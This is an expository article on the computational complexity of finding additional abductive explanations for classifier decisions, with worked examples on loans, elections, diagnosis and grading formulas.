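# How hard it is to find a second explanation for a classifier's decision, and whether having many explanations undermines formal ones

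## What an abductive explanation is and what counts as a second one

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed number of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's salary, age and debts, which are called features, and return "grant" or "refuse". Explainable AI is the field that looks for ways to give people reasons for such outputs. Formal explainability is the branch that derives those reasons from the classifier itself by logical proof. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this branch to two research teams that worked independently and published their first papers in 2018 and 2019.

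An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. Some papers call it a "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant) or a "sufficient reason". Every decision has at least one, and may have several or even more than anyone could read. An auditor who has only one of several explanations has to consider the others, and how much work that takes depends on what the auditor wants to know.

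### The definitions

Number the features 1, 2, …, n. An instance is the particular input whose classification someone wants to explain. Write it as v = (v₁, …, vₙ), with one value for each feature, and let c be the class that the classifier κ returns for it, so that κ(v) = c. Now pick a set X of features, hold them at the instance's values, and let the others run through every value they can take. If the class stays at c throughout, X passes the sufficiency check:

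for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The set of all n features always passes, since it leaves no feature free. X is an abductive explanation if it passes and if removing any one feature makes it fail. Marques-Silva points out that we don't need to try removing several features at once, because fixing extra features can never undo a guarantee. If some smaller part of X passed, removing a single feature outside that part would leave a set that still contains it, and that set would pass too.

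A contrastive explanation approaches the decision from the other side. It is a set Y of features that can change the decision if they alone may vary, and that loses this power if any one feature goes back to its fixed value:

there is a possible input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Abductive explanations show why a classifier made a decision, and contrastive ones show why it didn't make a different one. The formula for an abductive explanation begins with "for every" and the formula for a contrastive one begins with "there is", which accounts for most of the differences in how much computation they take.

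An explanation is called formal because its guarantee holds for every possible input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call explanations with this guarantee rigorous and those without it heuristic. Most popular tools are heuristic. They sample the classifier's behaviour around the instance and fit a simple model to the sample. Marques-Silva mentions a heuristic explanation of a bank's decision that fit both a declined application and an approved one. This cannot happen with an abductive explanation, because every application that matches its feature values gets the same class.

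*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how abductive explanations can differ from feature-importance scores. Its example is a small decision tree with three features and an instance for which the first feature alone guarantees the class. The only abductive explanation is {1}. The paper computes the scores that SHAP, the most widely used tool for rating feature importance, is designed to approximate. Feature 1 scores 0, while features 2 and 3, which appear in no abductive explanation, score about 0.08 and −0.5. The scores are calculated correctly, but they measure how the average output shifts as one learns a feature's value, so a zero doesn't mean that the feature played no part in the decision.

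The guarantee covers only the classifier's behaviour, so a valid abductive explanation can belong to a wrong or unfair decision. The guarantee also depends on which inputs the check treats as possible, and this choice can change the number of explanations. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives the example of a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with flu except pregnant women. One explanation for why Bob receives it is that he has flu and is not pregnant. If the check leaves out inputs that describe a pregnant man, a second explanation is that he has flu and is a man, even though the prescribing rule does not include gender.

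### A couple applies for a loan

Cooper and Marques-Silva use an example small enough to work by hand. A bank looks at a couple's two salaries (features 1 and 2) and two ages (features 3 and 4). It grants the loan if the higher salary reaches a minimum and the lower age is under a maximum, so the couple needs only one high enough salary and one person young enough.

Suppose both members of a couple earn enough and are young enough, so the bank grants the loan. Fixing feature 1, the first salary, and feature 3, the first age, guarantees the loan whatever the partner's salary and age, because the higher salary is then at least the first one and the lower age is at most the first one. Both features are needed, since with only the salary fixed, both ages could be too high, and with only the age fixed, both salaries could be too low. So {1,3} is an abductive explanation. By the same reasoning,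 so are {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and there are no others.

Both members of a second couple also earn enough, but both are too old, so the bank refuses. The only abductive explanation is {3,4}. Fixing the salaries doesn't help guarantee a refusal, since both are high, and if either age were left free, it could drop below the maximum and the bank could approve. The classifier and the four features are the same as before, so whether a decision has one explanation or four depends on the instance.

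A simple procedure can find one explanation. It starts with all the features, goes through them in some order, and drops each one if the remaining set still passes the sufficiency check. This takes one check per feature. For the first couple, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the procedure drops feature 1 because {2,3,4} passes, keeps 2 because {3,4} fails, drops 3 because {2,4} passes, and keeps 4, ending with {2,4}. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, it ends with {1,3}. The order, which has nothing to do with the couple, determines which of the four explanations they get.

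Each extra either-or condition doubles the number of explanations if both partners meet it. Suppose the bank also requires at least one partner to have a permanent job, and both do. Each of the four explanations must now include one of the two job features, and either will do, so there are eight. Forty features is not many for a real classifier, but if they form 20 such pairs, a couple for whom all 40 are true has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 abductive explanations, each 20 features long.

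The number of explanations can also grow without such a tidy structure. Cooper and Marques-Silva give another example, an election between two candidates treated as a classifier with one feature per vote. The result has more abductive explanations when the winner's margin is larger. If the winner has 11 of 21 votes, those 11 votes are the only explanation. If the winner has all 21, any 11 of them guarantee the result, so there are 352,716 explanations.

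### Each list determines the other

For the couple who got the loan, the contrastive explanations are {1,2} and {3,4}. The decision can change if both salaries fall or both ages rise, but changing only one of either pair is not enough. For the couple who did not get the loan, the contrastive explanations are {3} and {4}, because they would have got it if either partner had been younger.

The minimal hitting sets of each of these lists are the abductive explanations, and the reverse also holds. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave some set unhit. Hitting both {1,2} and {3,4} requires a salary and an age, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}, which are the four abductive explanations. In reverse, {1,2} and {3,4} each hit all four, while a mixed pair such as {1,3} misses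 {2,4}. For the refused couple, the only minimal set that hits both {3} and {4} is {3,4}.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for every classifier and every instance, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. They built on a 1980s theorem by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faulty systems. A set of features X passes the sufficiency check exactly when the features outside X cannot together change the decision. This means no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside X, so X hits every one. Similarly, a set Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y fail the check, which means no abductive explanation lies wholly outside Y.

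Two facts useful to an auditor follow. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, which happens exactly when it appears in at least one contrastive explanation. A feature is necessary if it appears in every abductive explanation, and any such feature forms a contrastive explanation by itself. For the first couple's loan, all four features are relevant and none is necessary. For the refused couple, both ages are necessary and the salaries are irrelevant.

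The two lists can have very different lengths. In the bank with 20 either-or pairs, the decision with 1,048,576 abductive explanations has just 20 contrastive ones, one for each pair. In principle, the long list can be derived from the short one. But the contrastive list is not always short. In the unanimous election, altering the result also takes 11 changed votes, so there are 352,716 contrastive explanations as well.

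### Four questions about a second explanation

Suppose an auditor has one explanation of the first couple's loan decision, {1,3}, and looks for a second. "A second explanation" could mean at least four things.

The auditor may only want to know whether another explanation exists. One does for this couple, but not for the refused couple. The first explanation was enough for the decision, and knowing that there is no other is valuable because it means nothing else would have been enough without the first.

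Or the auditor may want the next-best explanation, meaning the best one not already known. This requires a preference order, a rule for ranking explanations. Which explanations are best depends on the rule, as a small function from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows. The function has three yes/no features and returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1,1,1), five sets pass the sufficiency check: {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. With no preference order, all five are equally acceptable. Ordering by set inclusion ranks a set above any larger set that contains it, which leaves {3} and {1,2} as the best, and these are the abductive explanations. Ordering by size ranks sets with fewer features higher, so {3} alone is best. A user's own ranking of the features would give yet another order.

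Third, the auditor may want an other-best explanation, one that differs from those already known but is just as good. If explanations are ranked by size, {3} has no equal, because the next-best abductive explanation, {1,2}, is larger. For the couple with the loan, all four explanations have two features, so each has three equally good alternatives. A lender that reports "the shortest explanation" to the couple has therefore chosen one of four, whereas in the first example there was only one to report.

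Finally, the auditor may have a list of explanations, such as {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3}, and want to know whether it is complete. When the list has one entry, this is the same as asking whether another explanation exists. The questions differ for longer lists, because a search for a missing explanation must avoid every known one at the same time, and with the 20-pair bank there may be a million of them.

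### How to measure the cost

Complexity theorists classify questions by how the worst-case time needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes/no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if no one can find the proof quickly. The standard example of an NP question is whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve this problem, called SAT solvers, are the usual tool for computing formal explanations.

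The sufficiency check is in coNP as long as the classifier runs in polynomial time, which means that a "no" answer has a short proof. A single input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features but gets another class proves that the set fails, while proving that it passes may require ruling out every such input. The difficulty can also depend on the decision being explained. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that if a classifier approves whenever at least one of a list of and-conditions holds, explaining a refusal takes polynomial time, but explaining an approval does not, unless P = NP.

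An auditor might reasonably want two explanations that have little in common, since {1,3} and {1,4} hardly differ. Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that finding two explanations that differ in at least a given number of features is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding a single explanation for a linear classifier is easy. Cooper and Marques-Silva add that their proof uses one of the NP-hard problems that are easiest in practice, so usable methods may well exist.

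DP is the class of questions that ask whether an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. "Is X an abductive explanation?" is such a question because X must pass the sufficiency check (the coNP part), and removing any single feature from X must make it fail (the NP part).

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy is a step harder again. A typical question at this level is whether some choice works against every reply. One example is whether a decision has an abductive explanation with at most five features, meaning a set of five or fewer features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Even if someone guesses the right set, verifying it is a coNP problem. In general, deciding whether an explanation within a given size limit exists is complete for the second level, meaning it is as hard as any problem there. Researchers therefore usually settle for explanations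 from which no feature can be removed, rather than insisting on the shortest.

These labels describe worst cases. Marques-Silva stresses that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, so an NP-hard problem is not necessarily hopeless. The labels also rest on the assumption that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing polynomials by additions and multiplications (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*). We still don't know whether the solutions of an NP problem can be counted in polynomial time, so P versus NP is open as well.

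Enumeration means listing all explanations and showing that none is missing. Printing a million explanations takes longer than printing one, so it is fairer to measure running time against the size of the output as well as the input. *Enumeration Complexity* (2023) defines three standards. The weakest, output-polynomial time, requires the total time to be polynomial in the size of the input and the number of solutions together. A program can meet this standard and still print nothing until the end. Incremental polynomial time requires the wait for the next solution to be polynomial in the size of the input and the number of solutions already found, so results arrive along the way but the waits may lengthen. The strongest, polynomial delay, requires every wait to be polynomial in the size of the input alone, so the limit on each wait stays the same however many solutions have been found.

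Incremental polynomial time is closely linked to the auditor's fourth question. If a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, then all solutions can be listed in incremental polynomial time if and only if a program can take a list of solutions and, in polynomial time, either find one that is missing or certify that the list is complete.

Even with polynomial delay, listing every explanation can take a long time if there are many. At one explanation per millisecond, the full list takes about 17 minutes for the bank with 20 pairs and about 35 years with 40 pairs.

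Because of duality, an auditor who has all the contrastive explanations could compute the abductive ones as minimal hitting sets, without consulting the classifier again. But nobody knows whether minimal hitting sets can in general be listed in output-polynomial time. *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* (2026) calls this the most important open question in enumeration. According to *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman--Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing* (2026), the best known method dates from 1996 and takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. Its running time is roughly N to the power (log N / log log N), where N is the combined size of the two lists of explanations.

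It is again an open question whether one can always tell in polynomial time that a list of minimal hitting sets is complete, though for a short while in October 2026 it looked nearly settled. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) proved that no output-polynomial method for listing these sets exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that a standard version of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time. By the end of the month OpenAI had refuted it, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. The paper's link between satisfiability and listing minimal hitting sets still stands, but it no longer rules out an output-polynomial method.

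## Diagnosis from logical rules: the second-best explanation under three orders

The distinction between next-best and other-best explanations comes from research on automated diagnosis. A mechanic who finds that a car won't start uses rules about how cars work to reason backwards from the symptom to a possible cause, such as a flat battery. Logicians call this abduction, which gives abductive explanations their name. In *On the Complexity of Second-Best Abductive Explanations*, Liberatore and Schaerf (2015) asked how hard it is to find another explanation when some are already known. Their motivation was practical, since the best explanation of a symptom can be false. If a light bulb doesn't come on, a broken bulb is a more likely cause than a complicated series of events that blacked out the whole town, but the blackout may be what happened.

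### Hypotheses, manifestations and a theory

A problem of abduction has three parts. H is a set of hypotheses, which are the possible causes. M is a set of manifestations, which are the observed symptoms. T is a theory, a logical formula that links the two. A set A of hypotheses from H explains M if it meets two conditions:

- A and T are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together;
- A and T together imply every manifestation in M.

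Without the first condition, any contradictory set of hypotheses would explain everything, because a contradiction implies every statement.

*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sailor who turns up for the usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. The theory has three rules: if it is Wednesday, it rains; if it is Wednesday and calm, there is no race; and if it is Wednesday and stormy, there is no race. The hypotheses are Wednesday, calm, storm and rain. Both {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm} explain the missing race. So does {Wednesday, calm, rain}, since the definition allows unnecessary hypotheses. {Wednesday, calm, storm} is also an explanation, because no rule prevents a day from being both calm and stormy. If one did, adding storm to {Wednesday, calm} would contradict the theory, and the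 larger set would not be an explanation.

Liberatore and Schaerf compare three preference orders. With no order, all six explanations of the missing race are equally good. The best explanations under both set inclusion and size are {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm}.

Now suppose that someone already has a list of explanations, all of them best under the chosen order. The two kinds of second explanation differ in when one removes the list:

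next-best explanations = the best of (all explanations minus the list)

other-best explanations = (the best of all explanations) minus the list

A theory with a single rule is enough to show the difference between a next-best and an other-best explanation. Let the hypotheses be s and r, the manifestation t, and the theory T = {s → t}. The explanations are {s} and {s,r}, and r contributes nothing to the second. Whether explanations are ordered by set inclusion or by size, {s} is the only best one. Once {s} is on the list, {s,r} is next-best, but there is no other-best explanation.

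### Why one explanation need not help to find another

One might expect a known explanation to give the search for the next one a head start. In the worst case it gives none, and Liberatore and Schaerf prove this by showing how to add a ready-made explanation to any problem. Take a problem with hypotheses H, manifestations M and theory T. Add two new hypotheses, s and r, and replace the manifestations with a single new one, t. Apart from some renaming of variables, the new theory has four parts:

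1. s implies t.
2. r and all the old manifestations together imply t.
3. If r is true, the old theory T holds.
4. If s is true, r and all the old hypotheses are false.

The set {s} explains t because of part 1, and part 4 prevents any other hypothesis from joining it. Without s, the only way to reach t is through part 2, which requires r and all the old manifestations. The remaining hypotheses therefore have to explain the old manifestations under the old theory. So the new problem has exactly these explanations:

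{s}, and A ∪ {r} for every explanation A of the old problem.

The sailor's problem, changed in this way, has seven explanations: {s} and the old six with r added.

The new explanation {s} is among the best under all three orders, since no other explanation is a subset of it or has fewer hypotheses. It contains no information about the old problem, so anyone who has {s} and wants a second explanation must still solve the old problem. A fast method for finding second explanations would therefore also give a fast method for finding first ones. One would add s and r to the problem, supply {s} as the known explanation, and delete r from the result.

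The construction proves that a second explanation can be as hard to find as a first, but not that it always is. In a less contrived problem, the known explanation may share hypotheses with the others and narrow the search. Liberatore and Schaerf leave open whether there is a reverse construction that removes the known explanations from a problem and keeps all the others.

### The cost under each order

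The results use three more classes of difficulty. Σ₂ᵖ contains the second-level questions that ask whether some choice works against every reply. Π₂ᵖ contains the same questions with "yes" and "no" swapped, so they ask whether every choice has a successful reply. Δ₃ᵖ[log n] contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer by putting roughly log n Σ₂ᵖ questions to a perfect solver, where n is the input's length.

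| Question | No order | Set inclusion | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A a next-best explanation? | DP-complete | DP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does some next-best explanation contain hypothesis h? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₃ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Is A an other-best explanation? | DP-complete | DP-complete | DP-complete |

The entries for next-best explanations are the same as those for best explanations, where the list is empty. Having a list makes these questions neither easier nor harder.

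With no order, the two conditions in the definition are the two halves of a DP question. Consistency is the NP half, since a single situation in which A and T are all true proves it, and implication is the coNP half. The question is as hard as any in DP even when the candidate is the empty set. To show this, Liberatore and Schaerf take two unrelated formulas, F and G, and build a theory that is consistent exactly when F can be true. If the theory is consistent, it implies the manifestation exactly when G cannot be true.

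Under set inclusion, A must also have no superfluous hypotheses. A program can test this by removing one hypothesis at a time, as with the features of a classifier. This takes |A| + 2 tests in all, which the program can combine into one NP question and one coNP question. When it checks for a next-best explanation, it skips the test for a hypothesis h if A without h is already on the list.

Ordering by size is harder because a smaller explanation may share no hypotheses with A, so it is not enough to try removing hypotheses from A. One has to rule out every smaller set that is not on the list. To decide whether some next-best explanation contains h, one must first find the size of a next-best explanation, which Liberatore and Schaerf do by binary search. With 1,000 hypotheses, it takes about ten Σ₂ᵖ questions of the form "is there an explanation with at most k hypotheses?" to find the size,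 and one more to decide whether an explanation of that size contains h.

Checking an other-best explanation by size doesn't require a search for smaller ones, because the listed explanations are already known to be as small as possible. A new candidate is equally good if it explains the manifestations and has the same number of hypotheses. A next-best explanation can be larger than the listed ones, so checking it means ruling out smaller unlisted explanations. If the listed explanations have five hypotheses each, for example, a candidate with eight is next-best only if no unlisted explanation has five, six or seven.

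The shortcut also depends on the first explanation being as small as possible. Most searches stop at an explanation with no superfluous hypotheses, and its size is a poor guide to the smallest possible size.

The check stays DP-complete even when the size of the smallest explanations is known. The proof replaces each hypothesis hᵢ with a pair, cᵢ for "use hᵢ" and dᵢ for "leave it out", and adds a manifestation that either member of the pair implies. Every explanation must then include at least one member of each pair, and the smallest ones include exactly one. All explanations of the old problem, including those with superfluous hypotheses, become smallest explanations of the new one, so knowing their common size doesn't help with the check.

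### Keeping data from the first search

A search for an explanation usually turns up other information along the way. If it shows that h is in every explanation, for example, any later candidate without h can be rejected immediately. In a longer technical report with the same title, Liberatore and Schaerf (2018) ask whether such by-products can make later checks easier in general. They allow any amount of computation on the problem in advance, as long as the stored data are of polynomial size.

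With no order, data computed and stored in advance don't help, and the check remains as hard as DP. The proof uses the same theory for every problem of a given size. This theory contains every possible condition on three variables, each with its own switch, and the switches are extra hypotheses. The candidate explanation determines which conditions are on, so advance computation can't use any information specific to the problem.

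Preparation helps when explanations are ordered by size, because one can compute the smallest size in advance and store it as a single number. The complexity of checking whether a set is a smallest explanation then drops from Π₂ᵖ to DP (Theorem 13 of the report). The Π₂ᵖ result for the same check applies when nothing is computed in advance.

According to Theorem 12, the check for set inclusion is Π₂ᵖ-hard even with stored data, but the same report proves that the check is in DP without any. Extra data cannot make a check harder, since one can ignore them, so the two theorems conflict unless complexity classes that nearly all theorists believe to be different are the same. The DP result should be kept, because its proof is the short argument about removing hypotheses one at a time, whereas the proof of Theorem 12 assumes without proof that the check is Π₂ᵖ-hard. With DP in place of Π₂ᵖ, the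 rest of that proof works and shows that stored data don't help with set inclusion. The 2015 article retains the DP theorem but omits the part on stored data and leaves the question for future work.

### Which hypotheses vary, and how far apart explanations can be

A task between checking a single candidate and listing every explanation is finding which hypotheses vary from one explanation to another. Schmidt and colleagues call these hypotheses facets. If we count only explanations without superfluous hypotheses, a facet is a hypothesis that appears in at least one explanation but not all, so it is relevant but not necessary. For the missing race, "calm" and "storm" are facets, "Wednesday" is necessary, and "rain" is irrelevant. "Rain" would also be a facet if explanations with superfluous hypotheses counted.

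Facets exist exactly when there is more than one such explanation. If two such explanations differ, neither contains the other, so each has a hypothesis that the other lacks. Checking whether an explanation is the only one is therefore the same as checking for facets.

Deciding whether a hypothesis is a facet is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, but the difficulty depends on what kinds of rules the theory may contain. If every rule has the form "if a then b", it takes polynomial time. If rules can have several conditions and one conclusion, such as "if a and b then c", it is NP-complete, even though finding out whether an explanation exists still takes polynomial time. Such rules can never contradict each other, so all the hypotheses together are consistent, and if any explanation exists, the full set H is one. For arbitrary theories that hold when every variable is true, deciding whether an explanation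 exists is coNP-complete, while deciding whether a hypothesis is a facet remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Guaranteed consistency therefore makes it easier to find a first explanation, but helps much less in deciding whether a particular hypothesis is a facet.

Schmidt and colleagues also ask whether a problem has two explanations that differ in at least k hypotheses. This is NP-hard even when every rule has the form "if a then b", where finding facets is easy. The result resembles Cooper and Marques-Silva's for linear classifiers. However, Schmidt and colleagues let explanations include superfluous hypotheses, so two explanations that are far apart may differ mostly in hypotheses that aren't needed. For example, {Wednesday, calm} and {Wednesday, storm, rain} differ in three hypotheses, but one of the three, "rain", explains nothing.

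### What changes when the theory is a classifier

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) was an early application of this framework to machine learning. Létoffé and colleagues spell out the translation because the link between the two kinds of explanation had recently come into dispute. The theory is the classifier, written as a logical formula. Each feature has one hypothesis, that its value is the same as in the instance. The only manifestation is that the class is the one the classifier returned. A set of hypotheses then implies the manifestation exactly when the corresponding features pass the sufficiency check.

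The translation changes what a second explanation means. In diagnosis, the hypotheses are guesses and explanations compete, so if the battery turns out to be flat, there is less reason to suspect the fuel pump. In a classifier, the hypotheses are facts about the instance. All four explanations of the first couple's loan are true at once, and finding {2,4} does not make {1,3} less likely. Liberatore and Schaerf continue the search because the first explanation might be false. That reason doesn't apply here, so an auditor needs a different one, such as wanting to know whether age is in every explanation.

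Finding an explanation is also easier for a classifier than in diagnosis. Any set of the instance's own feature values is consistent, because the instance has them all, so only sufficiency needs checking, whereas diagnosis requires checking consistency too. The full set of feature values is always sufficient, so every decision has an explanation, and adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. In diagnosis, a symptom may have no explanation, and an extra hypothesis can produce a contradiction. According to *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), checking sufficiency is coNP-complete in general, and finding one abductive explanation takes a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. In diagnosis, even deciding whether an explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

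These properties make it much easier to find out whether an explanation is the only one. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove that a single sufficiency check decides whether a feature is necessary. The check fixes every other feature and tests whether they guarantee the decision. If they do, some explanation omits the feature. If they don't, every explanation includes it. Given an abductive explanation X, an auditor can run this check on each feature in X. If any feature is not necessary, a second explanation exists without it. If all of them are necessary, every explanation contains X, and since an abductive explanation has no superfluous features, X is the only one.

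In an example from Huang and colleagues, a classifier has four yes/no features and returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, if 1 and 4 are both 1, or if 3 and 4 are both 1. It returns 0 for the input (0,1,0,0), and {1,3} is an abductive explanation. Fixing every feature except 1 does not guarantee class 0, because feature 2 is 1 and changing feature 1 to 1 would change the class, so every explanation must include feature 1. Fixing every feature except 3 does guarantee class 0, since features 1 and 4 are both 0 and every condition needs at least one of them to be 1. A second explanation must therefore exist, and dropping the superfluous feature 2 from {1,2,4} yields {1,4}. In diagnosis, the same approach requires asking, for each hypothesis in the known explanation, whether any explanation exists without it, and each of those questions can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

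Liberatore and Schaerf's construction has a simple counterpart for classifiers. It adds two yes/no features, s and r, to a classifier, and the new classifier approves if s is 1, or if r is 1 and the old classifier approves. For an approved instance with s and r both set to 1, the abductive explanations are {s} and each of the old explanations with r added. As in the original construction, knowing {s} gives no information about the others. But this only shows that finding a second explanation for the new classifier is as hard as finding a first one for the old classifier. If a first explanation can be found in polynomial time, the construction doesn't make a second one hard to find.

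In diagnosis, a rule can prevent other hypotheses from joining s. This has no counterpart in a classifier, where {s} still passes the sufficiency check when any other feature is added. The literal definition of "next-best" is therefore awkward. The earlier example was a function that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1, with the input (1,1,1). After {3}, the next-best sets under either set inclusion or size are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, but the last two only add a useless feature to {3}. For classifiers, it makes more sense to apply the preference order only to abductive explanations, which leaves {1,2}.

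The table below compares diagnosis with classifiers under that restriction. "Any classifier" means any that runs in polynomial time. The last column covers classifiers whose sufficiency check also takes polynomial time. The entries for classifiers are upper limits, and the problem can be easier for particular kinds of classifier.

| Question | Diagnosis from rules | Any classifier | Classifier with a polynomial-time check |
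|---|---|---|---|
| Given one explanation, is there another? | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP | P |
| Is X an abductive explanation that is not on the list? | DP | DP | P |
| Does some abductive explanation that is not on the list contain a given feature? | Σ₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ | NP |
| Is X a smallest explanation among those not on the list? | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Given a smallest explanation, is X another one? | DP | coNP | P |

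The last column follows from counting sufficiency checks. Verifying that X is an abductive explanation takes |X| + 1 checks, so the test runs in polynomial time if each check does. To prove that a feature is in some abductive explanation, one can present that explanation and verify it in polynomial time, so this question is in NP. Similarly, a smaller unlisted explanation is a short proof that X is not the smallest one left, so that question is in coNP. If a smallest explanation is already available, it is enough to compare sizes and run one check.

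Dropping one level also changes which tools apply. SAT solvers can handle NP and coNP questions directly. For second-level questions, Liberatore and Schaerf recommend solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which can include explicit "for some" and "for every" conditions.

Huang and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature's value rises, even though checking sufficiency for them takes polynomial time. For decision trees, deciding relevance takes polynomial time, because a tree's contrastive explanations are easy to list. For classifiers that approve whenever at least one of a list of and-conditions holds, deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as hard as it is in diagnosis.

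## A monotonic grading formula: a second explanation is cheap, a long list is not

The output of a monotonic classifier never falls when a feature's value rises. Its classes must therefore be ordered from worst to best, and each feature must have a lowest and a highest value. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision takes so little computation for these classifiers that any difficulty in finding more explanations must come from how many there are.

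Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use a formula for students' grades as their example. A student gets marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project, and the final score is

score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

The minimum score is 9 for an A, 7 for a B, 5 for a C, 4 for a D and 2 for an E, and anything lower is an F. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and no project, which counts as 0. The score is 9.5, so the grade is an A.

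Two runs of the classifier are enough to check whether a set of features guarantees this grade, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. Every other input that matches the student on the fixed features lies between these two. If both get an A, so does everything in between. If either gets a different grade, the set fails. The check doesn't require knowing how the classifier works internally, so it can be used on a neural network as long as the network is monotonic.

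The table shows the search for one explanation. It starts with all four features fixed and tries to free them in turn.

| Feature to free | Lowest input | Grade | Highest input | Grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | stays fixed |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | stays fixed |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | becomes free |
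| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | becomes free |

Eight runs of the classifier, two per feature, give the explanation {quiz, exam}. Full marks on both guarantee a score of at least 9, whatever the homework and project marks are.

Finding a contrastive explanation takes the same amount of computation. The search begins with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the grade can still change. With the quiz fixed at 10, the grade can still range from E to A. Fixing the exam as well would guarantee an A, so the exam has to stay free. The homework and the project can both be fixed, so the explanation is {exam}. Trying to fix the exam before the quiz gives {quiz} instead.

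### Testing whether an explanation is the only one

For any classifier, monotonic or not, an abductive explanation X is the only one exactly when every feature i in X is necessary, meaning that the set of all features except i fails the sufficiency check. If one of these sets passes, deleting its superfluous features gives a second explanation without i, which takes at most n − 1 further checks.

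For the student, the first two rows of the table already contain the checks that the test requires. The search had not freed any feature when it reached the quiz or the exam, so each check fixed all the features except one. Both checks failed, so {quiz, exam} is the only explanation. If the search had freed the homework first, the check on the quiz would have left two features free, and its failure would not have proved that the quiz is necessary.

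The test gives the opposite answer for the first couple's loan. If the auditor knows {1,3} and leaves out the first salary, the other three features still guarantee the loan. Only one of the two ages is needed, so deleting the other leaves {2,3} or {2,4} as a second explanation.

Each check in the test leaves only one feature free, so it is easier than most sufficiency checks. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) points out that the classifier can be run once for each alternative value of that feature. A yes/no feature has one alternative value, so a single run shows whether it is necessary, even in a neural network. For features with few values, the test therefore takes polynomial time for every classifier that runs in polynomial time, which improves on the general coNP limit. A numerical feature can have infinitely many values, but if the classifier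 only compares it with thresholds, testing one value from each interval between thresholds is enough. Constructing the second explanation can still take a lot of computation, because deleting superfluous features requires checks with several features free at once.

### When several explanations are known

The test extends to a list of k known explanations, X₁ to Xₖ, by freeing one feature from each and fixing all the others. If the fixed set passes for some choice of freed features, deleting its superfluous features leaves an explanation that lacks at least one feature of every known one, so it is new. Conversely, any new explanation lacks at least one feature of each known explanation, because no abductive explanation contains another. Freeing one such feature from each leaves a fixed set that contains the new explanation and therefore passes. The list is therefore complete if no choice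 gives a set that passes.

A small monotonic classifier from Huang and colleagues illustrates this. It has four yes/no features and returns 1 if at least two of the first three are 1, so the fourth has no effect. Suppose the instance is (1,1,1,1) and an auditor knows the explanations {1,2} and {2,3}. There are four ways to choose one feature to free from each explanation. Choosing feature 2 from both leaves {1,3,4} fixed, which passes the check and shrinks to a third explanation, {1,3}. With all three explanations on the list, there are eight ways to choose, and each frees at least two of the first three features. At most one of those three stays fixed, so every check fails and the list is complete.

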